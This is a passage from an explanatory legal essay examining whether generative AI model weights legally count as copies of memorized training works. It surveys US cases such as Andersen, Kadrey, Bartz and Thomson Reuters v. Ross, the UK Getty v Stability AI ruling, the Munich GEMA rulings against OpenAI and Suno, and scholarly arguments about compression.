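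The lawyers misread the research. The spiral in the 2015 paper is a scatter of points, not a picture. Each point is a separate training example, and the model had learned where such points tend to fall. A diffusion model also doesn't keep a list of steps for each image, because training adjusts one set of weights on all the images. The lawyers also cited "progressive lossy compression", a phrase from a 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho and colleagues, as a way for a model to store its training data. Ho and colleagues used the phrase for encoding a picture that someone feeds into a finished model, so the lawyers presented the prediction claim as the storage claim.

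The complaint also concedes that an output is unlikely to be "a close match for any specific image in the training data". The lawyers attribute this to the program blending many stored images at once. But if the outputs rarely match any training image, they are poor evidence that the images are stored.

Within weeks of the complaint, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion by testing the 350,000 images that were repeated most often in the training data. The complaint was still wrong about nearly all the images. But a legal commentary criticizing the complaint, which the AI Incident Database reposted, was also wrong to say that Stable Diffusion doesn't store copies of any training images.

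### "Define compressed copies"

On 30 October 2023 Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed all but one of the claims in *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*. He called the complaint "defective in numerous respects", according to the page on the case at Law360, a legal news service. The surviving claim, Andersen's allegation that Stability had copied her images to train the model, doesn't depend on what the weights contain.

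The claims against Midjourney and DeviantArt depended on the model being a copy. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, the artists argued that anyone who distributes a program containing compressed copies is distributing the copies. Judge Orrick rejected this because the complaint did not make clear whether the program was supposed to contain actual copies. He told the artists to define "compressed copies" and support the definition with plausible facts. If they meant that the program holds instructions it can use to rebuild the images, they had to say so. Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, also describes this requirement.

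That demand was sensible because the definition would decide what evidence mattered. The artists filed a new complaint the following month that relied more on remarks by Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive. The original complaint had quoted him saying in August 2022 that Stable Diffusion had compressed "the knowledge of over 100 terabytes of images", which could refer to general regularities such as what dogs look like. The amended complaint used a stronger remark, in which he said the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

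The stronger remark, a promotional line, can't be literally true of a file that small, but it became evidence against the company that used it. It shows little about how the program works, but at this stage of a case a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' plausible factual allegations as true.

On 12 August 2024 Orrick let the copyright claims go forward. He also allowed a claim that Stability had induced other people to infringe by distributing the program, as well as claims against Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, a startup that had helped develop Stable Diffusion. The artists had by then cited research on extracting training images. Orrick wrote that the program might hold their works as algorithmic or mathematical representations, and that this was no obstacle to the claim at that point. He left for later the question of whether the extracted images came from a glitch, as Stability said,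 or from the program's design.

This is the most favorable thing an American judge has said about the copy claim. Orrick accepted that a work can be fixed as numbers in a model, which fits the statute's words about methods "later developed", but he did not find that Stable Diffusion contains any of the artists' work. The case was still pending before him on 29 August 2026, when *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), a chart from the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed it among 138 suits.

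### Why Judge Chhabria called a related theory "nonsensical"

In the same court, Richard Kadrey and two other authors sued Meta over Llama. They claimed, among other things, that the Llama models were themselves infringing derivative works because they could not function without the expressive information Meta had extracted from the authors' books. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed this claim in November 2023, calling it "nonsensical". He saw no way to understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books.

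The ruling answers that theory convincingly. A film of a novel follows the novel's plot and characters, while a language model can answer questions about unrelated subjects such as tax law. If needing a book's information made something an adaptation, an encyclopedia that drew on the book would be one too. In February 2024, a third judge in the district similarly dismissed a claim in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* that every ChatGPT answer is an infringing derivative work.

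The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had not alleged that Llama could reproduce their books, and Judge Chhabria did not decide what would follow if it could. Later extraction studies suggest that Richard Kadrey, at least, would have struggled to show that it could reproduce *Sandman Slim*.

Lemley and Cooper also read the early rulings as rejecting the idea that a model is by definition a derivative work of its training data, but they write that American courts "have not yet confronted" whether a model is a copy. Lemley has represented defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, though he had no clients as of July 2026. His past work could give him a reason to stress the plaintiffs' defeats, but here he and Cooper interpret those defeats narrowly.

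### Copies assumed in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Judge William Alsup came closest to addressing the question in the suit that three authors brought against Anthropic. At a hearing on 22 May 2025, the authors relied on their expert's theory that a language model holds the books it trained on in compressed form. In his *Order on Fair Use* a month later, Alsup assumed the theory was correct, describing a trained model as having mapped the books so completely that it could have reproduced them almost verbatim if prompted. Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to block such text, and the authors did not allege that any infringing passage had reached users.

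Alsup assumed that Claude's weights contained the books, which is more than experiments have shown. Ahmed and colleagues later recovered only a few books nearly whole from Claude. But because the plaintiffs lost on training despite that assumption, other AI companies can now argue that training was fair use even if the weights contain the books.

He answered the compression theory with a comparison to human readers and writers. If someone read all the modern classics, memorized them and then wrote a blend of their best prose, he said, this would "of course" not violate the Copyright Act. He thought it unthinkable to charge people each time they recall a book from memory or draw on it in their own writing. The authors had also complained that training would lead to a flood of competing works, and he replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well could do the same.

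As a legal argument, comparing a model to a well-read person leaves out a difference that matters under section 101. Nobody treats a reader's brain as a copy of the novels in it. Anthropic can duplicate a model's weights exactly, on as many machines as it likes, which nobody can do with a reader's memory. If a book is in those weights, each duplicate may be a new copy in the statutory sense, and the comparison doesn't help a court decide whether it is.

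The comparison fits better with the fair use part of the decision, where a judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. Alsup found that training had a very different purpose from the books themselves. He also approved of Anthropic buying printed books to scan. He did not excuse the company for downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library, and Fortune (2025) reported that this part would go to trial. Anthropic instead agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, which ended the dispute before an appeals court could review what Alsup had said about training or about copies in the weights.

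### The second ruling that week

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, this time on whether Meta's use of books by the thirteen authors then suing it was fair. He agreed that training had a highly transformative purpose but disagreed with Alsup about much else. Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta* quotes him on whether training on protected works without permission is illegal: "in most cases the answer will likely be yes". He worried that a model can produce huge numbers of competing books at little cost, even if none of them copies a sentence. He called Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren "inapt", because teaching a child to write doesn't let one person produce endless commercial text. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence that its models would harm the market for their books in this way.

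The court in *Kadrey* treated memorization as a question of fact. Meta had taken steps to stop its models from reproducing text, and even prompts designed to extract memorized passages produced no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Chhabria concluded that the models could not substitute for the books by reproducing them.

The extraction studies are consistent with the judge's finding for Kadrey. The evidence is less clear for Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly a third of his *We Were Eight Years in Power* by the more sensitive test of 2026. The evidence would have been very different in a suit by the owner of the Harry Potter copyright. The judge's finding covered only the thirteen plaintiffs' books, so it does not rule out that Llama has memorized others.

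Neither judge asked whether a copy that stays in the weights after training needs its own justification. Courts assess fair use separately for each use, which is why Alsup could approve the training copies and reject the pirated library. A developer copies a novel to train a model, but it keeps the weights to sell a service, and a company such as Meta also publishes them for anyone to download. If a court found the novel in the weights, it might excuse all of these uses or only some.

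The plaintiffs in *Bartz* sued over a model that Anthropic keeps on its own servers, so Judge Alsup did not have to consider downloads of the weights. Meta publishes its weights, but in 2023 the court in *Kadrey* dismissed the claim that the Llama models were themselves infringing works.

### What the Copyright Office said about weights

The U.S. Copyright Office had discussed this gap about six weeks before the two rulings, in the third part of its study of copyright and AI, which deals with training and was released on 9 May 2025. On pages 28 and 29, the Office argues that weights can hold fixed copies of works. It reasons that if a model produces a training example verbatim, or something substantially similar, and the user's prompt did not supply that text, the text must exist in some form in the weights. In its view, whether the weights infringe depends on whether the model has memorized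 a substantial amount of protected expression from the work at issue.

This avoids both extremes of the *Andersen* argument: that a model is a copy of a work merely because its developer trained it on that work, and that numbers in a file are exempt merely because nobody can read them. The part about the prompt also excludes cases like the *Star Trek* monologue, where a model only repeats what someone has just typed.

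If a model contains a protected novel, even someone who had no part in training it could infringe the copyright by copying the weights. The Office thought there was a strong argument that such copying falls within the author's exclusive rights, leaving aside defenses such as fair use.

The Office's opinion doesn't bind judges, although they often give its views some weight. It issued the report in an unusual "pre-publication" form, and the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, lost her job the next day, as Mass Law Blog recounts. None of this affects the argument about weights, whose weak point is that it doesn't specify how easily a model must reproduce a text for its weights to count as a copy. By that argument, a model that recites a passage every time and one that needs a million attempts both have the text in their weights "in some form".

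### Rulings in 2026 about other copies

Several judges have let authors' suits continue in 2026 without deciding whether a model's weights are a copy. In April, Judge Charles Breyer refused to dismiss a case against the software company Databricks because the authors had enough evidence that it had made unauthorized copies of their books, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors’ AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). In May, Judge Jon Tigar allowed most of a similar case against the chipmaker Nvidia to continue. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that the authors had plausibly alleged that their books were in Nvidia's training dataset.

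These plaintiffs have little reason to argue that the model itself is a copy, which is harder to prove. They can use the dataset or records of the download to show that a company copied a book into a dataset, and the companies often concede this copy and rely on fair use. Showing that the book is in the weights requires an expert, access to the model and a legal definition that no American court has yet provided. Even if the plaintiffs succeeded, the claim might cover only the few books that the model can recite, which doesn't suit a class action on behalf of thousands of authors.

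AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson denied most of Stability AI's motion to dismiss the American suit brought by the photo agency Getty Images. The ruling allows Getty to gather evidence about Stable Diffusion, but it does not decide what the model contains.

In *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, independent recording artists sued the company behind Udio, a program that generates songs. In May 2026 a federal court in New York dismissed their derivative-work claim but let them pursue a claim that the company had circumvented access controls, according to Bloomberg Law's case summary (2026). Derivative-work claims are especially difficult for recordings because the Copyright Act protects only the actual recorded sounds, so another musician may imitate a singer closely without infringing the recording. The musicians would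 have a better argument if researchers extracted the recorded sounds themselves from a music model, but that argument would be about copies rather than derivative works.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use did so in a case about non-generative AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, trained a competing search tool on material derived from those headnotes. When a lawyer typed in a question, the tool found relevant passages from court opinions but did not write answers of its own.

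In 2023 the trial judge, Bibas, sent the dispute to a jury, but he later changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on most of it (Bibas, 2025). He added that "only non-generative AI is before me today". Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, thought the distinction between generative and non-generative AI was murky because Bibas did not explain why the legal analysis should differ.

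The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for protection, and that Ross's use of them was unfair because it served a very similar purpose and was meant to compete directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but that lawyers expect plaintiffs to rely on the reasoning in generative AI cases anyway.

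People on both sides of those cases disagree about how far *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) was written for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. A chatbot company can point out that it isn't building a rival to any one book, but a newspaper could answer that a chatbot that summarizes the news competes with it.

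The ruling matters here mainly because Thomson Reuters won without having to show that the model was a copy. Ross's copying took place before and during training, so the court did not need to ask whether any headnote remained in the finished tool. Copyright owners who can win this way will have less reason to prove what is in a model's weights. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California and New York, where most of the large generative AI cases are pending.

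As of early December 2026, no American court has decided whether a generative model's weights are a copy of the works it memorized. *Andersen* could produce a ruling, since Orrick has already allowed the theory and the artists now have to prove it. *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft may also require one. The newspaper has asked for the destruction of any models that incorporate its articles, and a judge could hardly order that without first deciding whether the models contain the articles.

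## Why have courts in London and Munich reached opposite answers?

Courts in London and Munich have ruled on whether a model's weights are a copy, which American judges have yet to decide. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs it was trained on. On 11 November a Munich court held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of nine song lyrics, and in July 2026 it ruled the same way about a music generator. The judges describe neural networks differently, but they also considered different claims and evidence under different laws.

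### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

The photo agency Getty Images first accused Stability AI of copying its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped that claim during the trial because Stability had trained the model outside the UK. British copyright law doesn't cover copying done abroad.

Getty kept a claim about importing. British law lets a copyright owner sue over imported copies, such as pirated records. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act forbid a business to import or deal in an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Under section 27(3), an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. A judge therefore has to imagine that the manufacturer, or in this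 case the data center, was in the UK.

Getty argued that Stability would have infringed its copyright if it had trained the model in Britain, because training involves copying the photographs. Getty said this made the model an infringing copy, which Stability had brought into the country. This argument doesn't require the photographs to be in the weights, and William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty never said they were. The artists suing Stability in San Francisco had called the same program a store of compressed copies.

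The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted most of the other steps in Getty's argument. She held that an "article" can be intangible, so the rule can apply to a file of weights (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). She also found that Stability had trained the model on some of Getty's works, that offering the weights for download in the UK amounted to importing them, and that if the weights were an infringing copy, Stability would have known or had reason to know (Paul Weiss, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Getty lost because she held that the weights were not an infringing copy.

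In the passage that Wiggin (2025) quotes, Smith said that Stability's copying of the photographs while making the model was not enough to make the model an infringing copy. The weights change as the software processes the photographs, but in her view the finished weights "do not store an infringing copy". She called Getty's central argument "entirely misconceived". Similarly, if a critic photocopies a whole book without permission to write a review, the photocopy may infringe the copyright, but the review doesn't become a copy of the book.

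The wording of section 27(3) gives some support to Getty's reading, since it refers to how an article was made and doesn't mention what it contains. But the section still defines a "copy", which helps Stability, because it is odd to call something a copy of a photograph when it contains no part of the photograph.

The expert evidence was, correctly, that the weights do not store the pixel values of the training images. But a JPEG file doesn't store pixel values either, and a program can still rebuild the picture from it. The more useful test is whether a program can rebuild a particular picture from the weights. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that this was possible for about a hundred images that were repeated many times in the training data. Getty didn't ask the court to find that Stable Diffusion had memorized any of its photographs, so the judge's statement that the model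 stores none of them rests largely on a point that nobody disputed.

In December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). The Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026, after a preview by Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment had been reported by early December. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy in the UK even if its weights hold no trace of any photograph, and extraction experiments would be irrelevant to such a claim. If Getty loses, the next claimant will probably have to prove memorization.

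### *GEMA v OpenAI*

GEMA, the German society that licenses music on behalf of composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, among them "Atemlos durch die Nacht" ("Breathless Through the Night"). ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI replied that its models don't store particular training texts and that the weights reflect only what the models learned from the training data as a whole.

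The Munich court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. The lyrics were too long and complex for the model's output to match them by chance, and the judges held that they did not need to decide how memorization works as long as the lyrics were reproducibly contained in the model. OpenAI has appealed.

Leaving the mechanism open was reasonable. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization also depends only on whether someone can reconstruct the text from the model, by whatever means. When a user asks for a song's lyrics, the prompt doesn't supply them, so they must come from somewhere else. Cooper and Grimmelmann, by contrast, had typed in the *Star Trek* monologue themselves.

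### Six songs from a music generator

GEMA's second case, which was harder to prove, concerned Suno, an American company whose program turns a written request into a recorded song. In *GEMA v Suno*, Munich Regional Court I (2026) considered the music, but not the lyrics, of six works: "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

Suno had trained its model in the United States on millions of complete recordings, and it didn't dispute that these songs were among them. Its software cut each recording into slices of about 10 to 50 milliseconds and turned them into tokens that describe features such as volume and timbre, discarding detail by design.

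GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same request 4 times for "Mambo No. 5", 8 for "Rasputin", 12 for "Forever Young", 14 for "Daddy Cool", 124 for "Big in Japan" and 176 for "Atemlos". For each song, they gave the court the recording they considered the clearest infringement.

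Suno argued that the lyrics had pushed the model toward the original tunes, because their syllable count and stresses shape the rhythm and even the melody. The judges disagreed, because a songwriter can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance number, and the words don't determine the pitch of any note. They also rejected the idea that repeating a request steers the model. The weights and probabilities are the same on every run, so a repeated request is just another draw from the same probabilities.

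The judges listened to the recordings and compared scores. The output for "Atemlos" had the same key and tempo as the original and an almost identical chorus melody, though it lacked the introduction and the short ending. The judges described the output for "Daddy Cool" as a simplified but complete version. Given the length of the songs, they ruled out chance as an explanation for the similarities.

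That conclusion is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than a page of a novel reproduced word for word would be. GEMA chose the clearest match from as many as 176 requests, each producing two recordings, and the judges asked whether the original was recognizable, which is a looser test than near-exact reproduction. Giving the model the lyrics of songs released after its training would have been a good check, because any resemblance to those tunes would be coincidence. The judges also cited some outside evidence from *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues, which found that Suno's model was especially prone to reproduce a song's music when given nonsense words that imitated the sound of its lyrics.

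Suno also argued that its weights had too little room for even 1% of the training data, and that it made no sense for the model to have stored these six songs in particular. The judges correctly replied that the total capacity was irrelevant, because GEMA claimed only that the six songs were in the weights. As with Stable Diffusion, a limit on the total doesn't show whether any particular work is stored. Repetition probably explains why it would be these six. It makes memorization more likely, and Suno had acknowledged that training data can contain several versions of the same work, which is to be expected for hits.

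The judges refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert. They said that whether numbers in a model can be a copy was a legal question, and that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the recordings. But an expert with access to the weights might have measured the probability the model assigned to the original recordings, as researchers do with open-weight language models. That would have been better evidence than a selected recording of each song.

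### What counts as a reproduction

Munich Regional Court I based its ruling on Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which gives authors control over direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction "by any means and in any form". German courts understand a reproduction to be any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or with the help of a device. In Suno's case, the court found that the songs were fixed in the weights on servers and that anyone with a computer could hear them by using the program.

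Suno objected that nobody can play a file of weights, since there is no "parameter player". The Munich judges answered that people need to be able to perceive the song, not the individual weights. Suno also argued that a copy must be a precise and identifiable object, citing a 2018 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the taste of a cheese could not be a copyright work. The judges said that this requirement determines whether something is a work, and that nobody doubts a tune can be one.

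The Munich judges also held that a reproduction can exist even if only someone with special knowledge and full access to the weights could get the work out, and that it need not be repeatable. This rule is broader than the one Lemley and Cooper expect from American courts, under which a model would contain a copy only if extraction were straightforward. In Munich, the difficulty of extraction mattered for a different right, that of making works available to the public, which means that people can get them whenever they choose. The judges rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had infringed this right because a user who may need up to 176 attempts can't do that. But they found that Suno had infringed a more general right to communicate the works to the public.

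The court ordered Suno to stop reproducing the six works in Germany by storing them as parameters in a model, as it had done in versions 3.5 and 4. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The order applies in Germany because Suno had kept the model on servers there to serve German users quickly. After the hearing, Suno told the court that it no longer stored any weights in the country, but the judges disregarded this as too late. The judgment is not final, but GEMA can enforce parts of it now if it provides security.

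### The exception for text and data mining

Under EU law, a copy in the weights may still be lawful if an exception covers it. The text and data mining (TDM) exception, in a 2019 directive, lets people copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rightholder has not opted out. The analysis must be aimed at generating information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

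The Munich judges accepted that the text and data mining exception covers the copies a developer makes to assemble training data, and that the statistical relationships a model learns are patterns of the kind it allows. But they held that it does not cover a song that ends up in the weights, because the exception permits copying for analysis and a memorized song doesn't serve any further analysis. The exception also does not compensate authors, which the judges considered acceptable only if the copying does not interfere with an author's ability to profit from the work.

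The judges went further in one passage, saying that if developers can't prevent memorization with current methods, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works. This is hard to reconcile with their view that it covers preparing the training data. Large models generally memorize something, so under this rule the exception would rarely cover AI training. The judges didn't need the rule to decide Suno's case, because they found that Suno lacked lawful access to the songs, having got around a technical barrier on YouTube to download them. That finding would still defeat Suno's defense if a higher court read the exception more broadly.

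### American law in a Munich court

In the same judgment, the court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States. A German statute lets a collecting society bring all its claims against the same infringer in one court, and the judges held that this includes claims about acts abroad. They found that Suno had infringed American copyright by downloading the songs and preparing copies for training, and ordered it to stop using the six works for training in the United States without permission.

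The Munich judges rejected Suno's fair use defense mainly because of what the program produced. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup had stressed that no infringing text reached users and said the plaintiffs would have a different case if it had. The Munich judges thought the case before them was different in that way. Suno answered that such outputs were extremely rare and that GEMA's own staff had asked for them. An American court might give those points more weight.

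The court found the songs in the weights under German law but left open whether the weights are a copy under American law. It cited Lemley and Cooper and the U.S. Copyright Office on that question but didn't need to decide it, because the copies Suno had made in preparation for training were enough.

### The Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company v Google*

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice may not settle the dispute. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued over Google's Gemini chatbot. A Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training on press articles is a reproduction, whether the text and data mining exception permits it, and whether the chatbot's answers infringe publishers' rights.

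An advocate general advises the Court of Justice of the European Union before it rules, but the advice isn't binding. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court to treat the training questions as hypothetical and decline to answer them (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives his two reasons. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view the right that EU law gives press publishers over the "online use" of their publications does not cover training.

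He considered that Google's chatbot might infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances by retrieving articles from the web in real time and reusing them in its answers. Those answers are weak evidence of what the weights contain. When a program fetches an article and gives it to the model with the user's question, the text in the answer may come from the article, just as it may come from the user's prompt.

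Szpunar still discussed training at length to help the Court, but warned that some of his views on it were provisional. He dealt with the finished weights separately, in a passage headed "The trained model in itself". That passage falls under a broader heading, which is that using works for training "involves acts of reproduction". The broader heading also covers the copies developers make before and during training, so it doesn't by itself show that he sides with Munich on the weights.

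His headings on the TDM exception suggest that he reads it as covering training. EU law also requires an exception to pass a three-step test: it must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder. According to his headings, the test "does not call for a different interpretation", there is no conflict with normal exploitation, and the harm is not unreasonable. The Munich judges also thought the exception allowed developers to assemble training data, and developers would have a stronger defense for doing so if the Court adopted his reading. That would not settle whether a memorized song left in the weights is also lawful.

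If the Court follows his main advice, it won't answer either question in this case, and the judges hearing OpenAI's appeal would have to decide for themselves or refer their own questions. A later answer from the Court of Justice would bind German courts but not British ones, which have not had to follow its new decisions since the end of 2020.

### Learning, storage and compression in the judgments

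In London, Smith described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Getty had already accepted that the weights stored none of its photographs, so the word "learnt" probably didn't decide the case. But that concession doesn't justify "purely", because networks can learn general patterns and memorize particular examples at the same time, as the experiments with wrong answers in addition tables show. The sentence would be a poor guide in cases where the claimant does have evidence of memorization, but AI companies may well quote it there.

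The Munich judges explicitly used the compression comparison to answer Suno's objections. When Suno argued that its tokens lose detail, the judges pointed out that an MP3 file discards sound too, and that the Court of Justice treats saving a song in MP3 format as reproduction. When Suno said that the weights held no separate, identifiable song, the judges compared the model to a progressive JPEG, which stores a rough version of the whole picture and then adds finer detail in stages, so the information about any one part of the picture is spread through the file.

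Both comparisons show only that a file can lose detail or spread it around and still be a copy. The judges relied on the recordings, not the comparisons, as proof that the six songs were in the model.

The comparison is weaker for retrieving the song, because Suno's model, unlike a JPEG, needs a prompt. Suno argued that a copy must not depend on context in this way. The judges answered that, with full access to the weights, the stored song is independent of context and reproducible. Someone who controls the model can remove the randomness and get the same recording from the same prompt every time, but they still have to provide the prompt. The judges' other answer, that the law doesn't require a copy to be repeatable, is more convincing.

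Suno wanted an expert to testify that its model doesn't work like a large database, but the Munich judges said this was unnecessary because they had never assumed that it did. In the OpenAI case, they left open how the model memorizes. They read the text and data mining exception as covering the patterns a model extracts but not the works it retains. This reading treats the model as both learning and storing, which describes the technology better than either side's preferred word alone.

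### How much each difference explains

| | *Getty v Stability AI* | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *GEMA v Suno* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Image diffusion model | Language model | Music model combining a transformer and a diffusion model |
| Question about the weights | Are they an infringing copy because of how Stability made them? | Do they contain nine song lyrics? | Do they contain the music of six works? |
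| Evidence that the works were recoverable | None, since Getty didn't say they were stored | Lyrics produced after simple prompts | One recording per work, chosen from the results of 4 to 176 requests |
| Main provision | Section 27(3) of the UK Act | EU reproduction right, as German law applies it | EU reproduction right, as German law applies it |
| Ruling on the weights | Not an infringing copy | A reproduction | A reproduction |
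| Status | Appeal heard in November 2026 | OpenAI has appealed | Not final |

The two courts were asked different questions and given different evidence, which explains most of the split. If Getty had brought its London argument to Munich, it would probably have lost there too, because the Munich judges required the work to be fixed in the weights and perceptible with the help of a device, and Getty accepted that its photographs weren't stored. If GEMA had brought its recordings to London, Smith could not have relied on her main reason for rejecting Getty's claim, that the model stored none of the works, without first dealing with that evidence.

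Those two differences are hard to separate, because what a claimant can prove affects what it asks the court to decide. Stable Diffusion had generated some pictures with versions of Getty's watermark on them, and Getty used these in its trademark claim, most of which failed. They would have been poor evidence that the model had stored a photograph, because the same watermark appears on many pictures and the model could learn to draw it without memorizing any one of them.

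Differences between the statutes explain less of the disagreement than the table suggests. Britain's general definition of copying is also broad, covering reproduction "in any material form" and electronic storage, and Parliament adapted British copyright law to the 2001 directive while the UK was in the EU. A song memorized in weights on a British server could plausibly meet that definition. The British statute mattered mainly because section 27(3) gave Getty an argument that avoided the issue of storage. After dropping its claim about training in the UK, Getty could still argue from the way Stability made the model. GEMA did not need that argument, because it could point to weights on German servers and music generated from them.

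The type of model explains very little of the legal disagreement. Suno's program contains a diffusion model, as Stable Diffusion does, and the Munich judges still found a copy. The type of model may matter more for the evidence, because researchers have extracted only a tiny share of Stable Diffusion's training images, mostly ones that were repeated many times. A photo agency whose pictures each appear only a few times would have much less chance of recovering one than GEMA had with some of the best-known songs in Germany.

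## Should the law rely on the comparison at all?

The Munich judges answered some of Suno's objections by comparing its model to an MP3 file and a progressive JPEG. Scholars disagree about whether courts should make such comparisons, partly because they disagree about what experiments have shown and what copyright should cover, but some of the argument is only about the word "compression".

### Getting the work back out

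Cooper and Grimmelmann argue, without relying on the comparison to a JPEG, that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. They start from the Copyright Act's definition, under which an object's status as a copy depends on whether people can perceive or reproduce the work from it. If someone transfers the film *Barbie* from a Blu-ray disc to a computer drive, at a lower resolution and in a different file format, the drive is a copy of *Barbie* because a program can play the film from it. The same drive can also be a copy of *Oppenheimer*. By the same reasoning, if someone can reconstruct a long passage of a novel from a model's weights, the weights are a copy of that passage.

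The amended version of Chiang's JPEG, in which only the memorized parts are sharp, makes a legal difference because each author has to show that their own work is in one of those parts. If the whole picture were equally blurred, every author whose work was in the training data would be in the same position.

The essay also answers a joke by the economist Tyler Cowen about *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper sued in December 2023, citing examples in which ChatGPT had continued its articles almost verbatim for hundreds of words. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the program to get these results. Cowen suggested suing toothpick makers too, since anyone who measured a toothpick precisely enough and converted its length into binary could find the day's lead article in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a person could find any text in a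 toothpick this way, so the text must come from the choice of where and how to measure. A model can't produce every possible output. One trained only on paintings of famous landmarks might return a memorized painting of the Eiffel Tower, but no prompt would make it return a genuine photograph of someone who was never in its training data. In the newspaper's examples, ChatGPT had also supplied text that was not in the prompts.

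A copy in the weights may still be lawful. Google kept complete scans of millions of books so that people could search them, but it showed users only short snippets, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that this was fair use. Cooper and Grimmelmann think it is better to defend a model as fair use than to deny that it reproduces the works it has memorized, but they take no position on who should win the pending cases. They disclose that Cooper joined Microsoft Research after finishing the essay and that they discussed it at length with members of Google DeepMind's legal department, though neither company has much reason to welcome its main conclusion.

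### Is the whole model a compressed training set?

Franceschelli and colleagues apply the comparison to everything in the training data. In their account, training is the compression program, running the model is decompression, the prompt is a decoding key, and the weights are the compressed file.

As evidence, they use "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence that the linguist Noam Chomsky made up in 1957 to show that a sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense. They gave it to Llama 3 70B one word at a time. After "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for other colors such as red. It assigned each of the remaining words a probability above 0.9. A model that had learned English without memorizing the sentence would assign these words very low probabilities, so Llama must have memorized it.

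That is convincing for this sentence, which linguists have been quoting for nearly seventy years, but it has little bearing on a web page that appeared in the training data once. Franceschelli and colleagues accept that training preserves some works much better than others, but still hold that someone could in principle decompress the individual works. The experiments don't support this. Llama 3.1 70B has almost no recoverable text from *Sandman Slim*, and the weights of a large model can hold only a small part of its training text.

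Their legal conclusions, which mostly concern EU law, depend on this claim. They consider the weights a reproduction of the training works or, more likely, a derivative work. On this view, the model's output derives from the weights, so generating even an answer about tax law would require permission from the owners of the training data, including any novelists, who might ask for payment.

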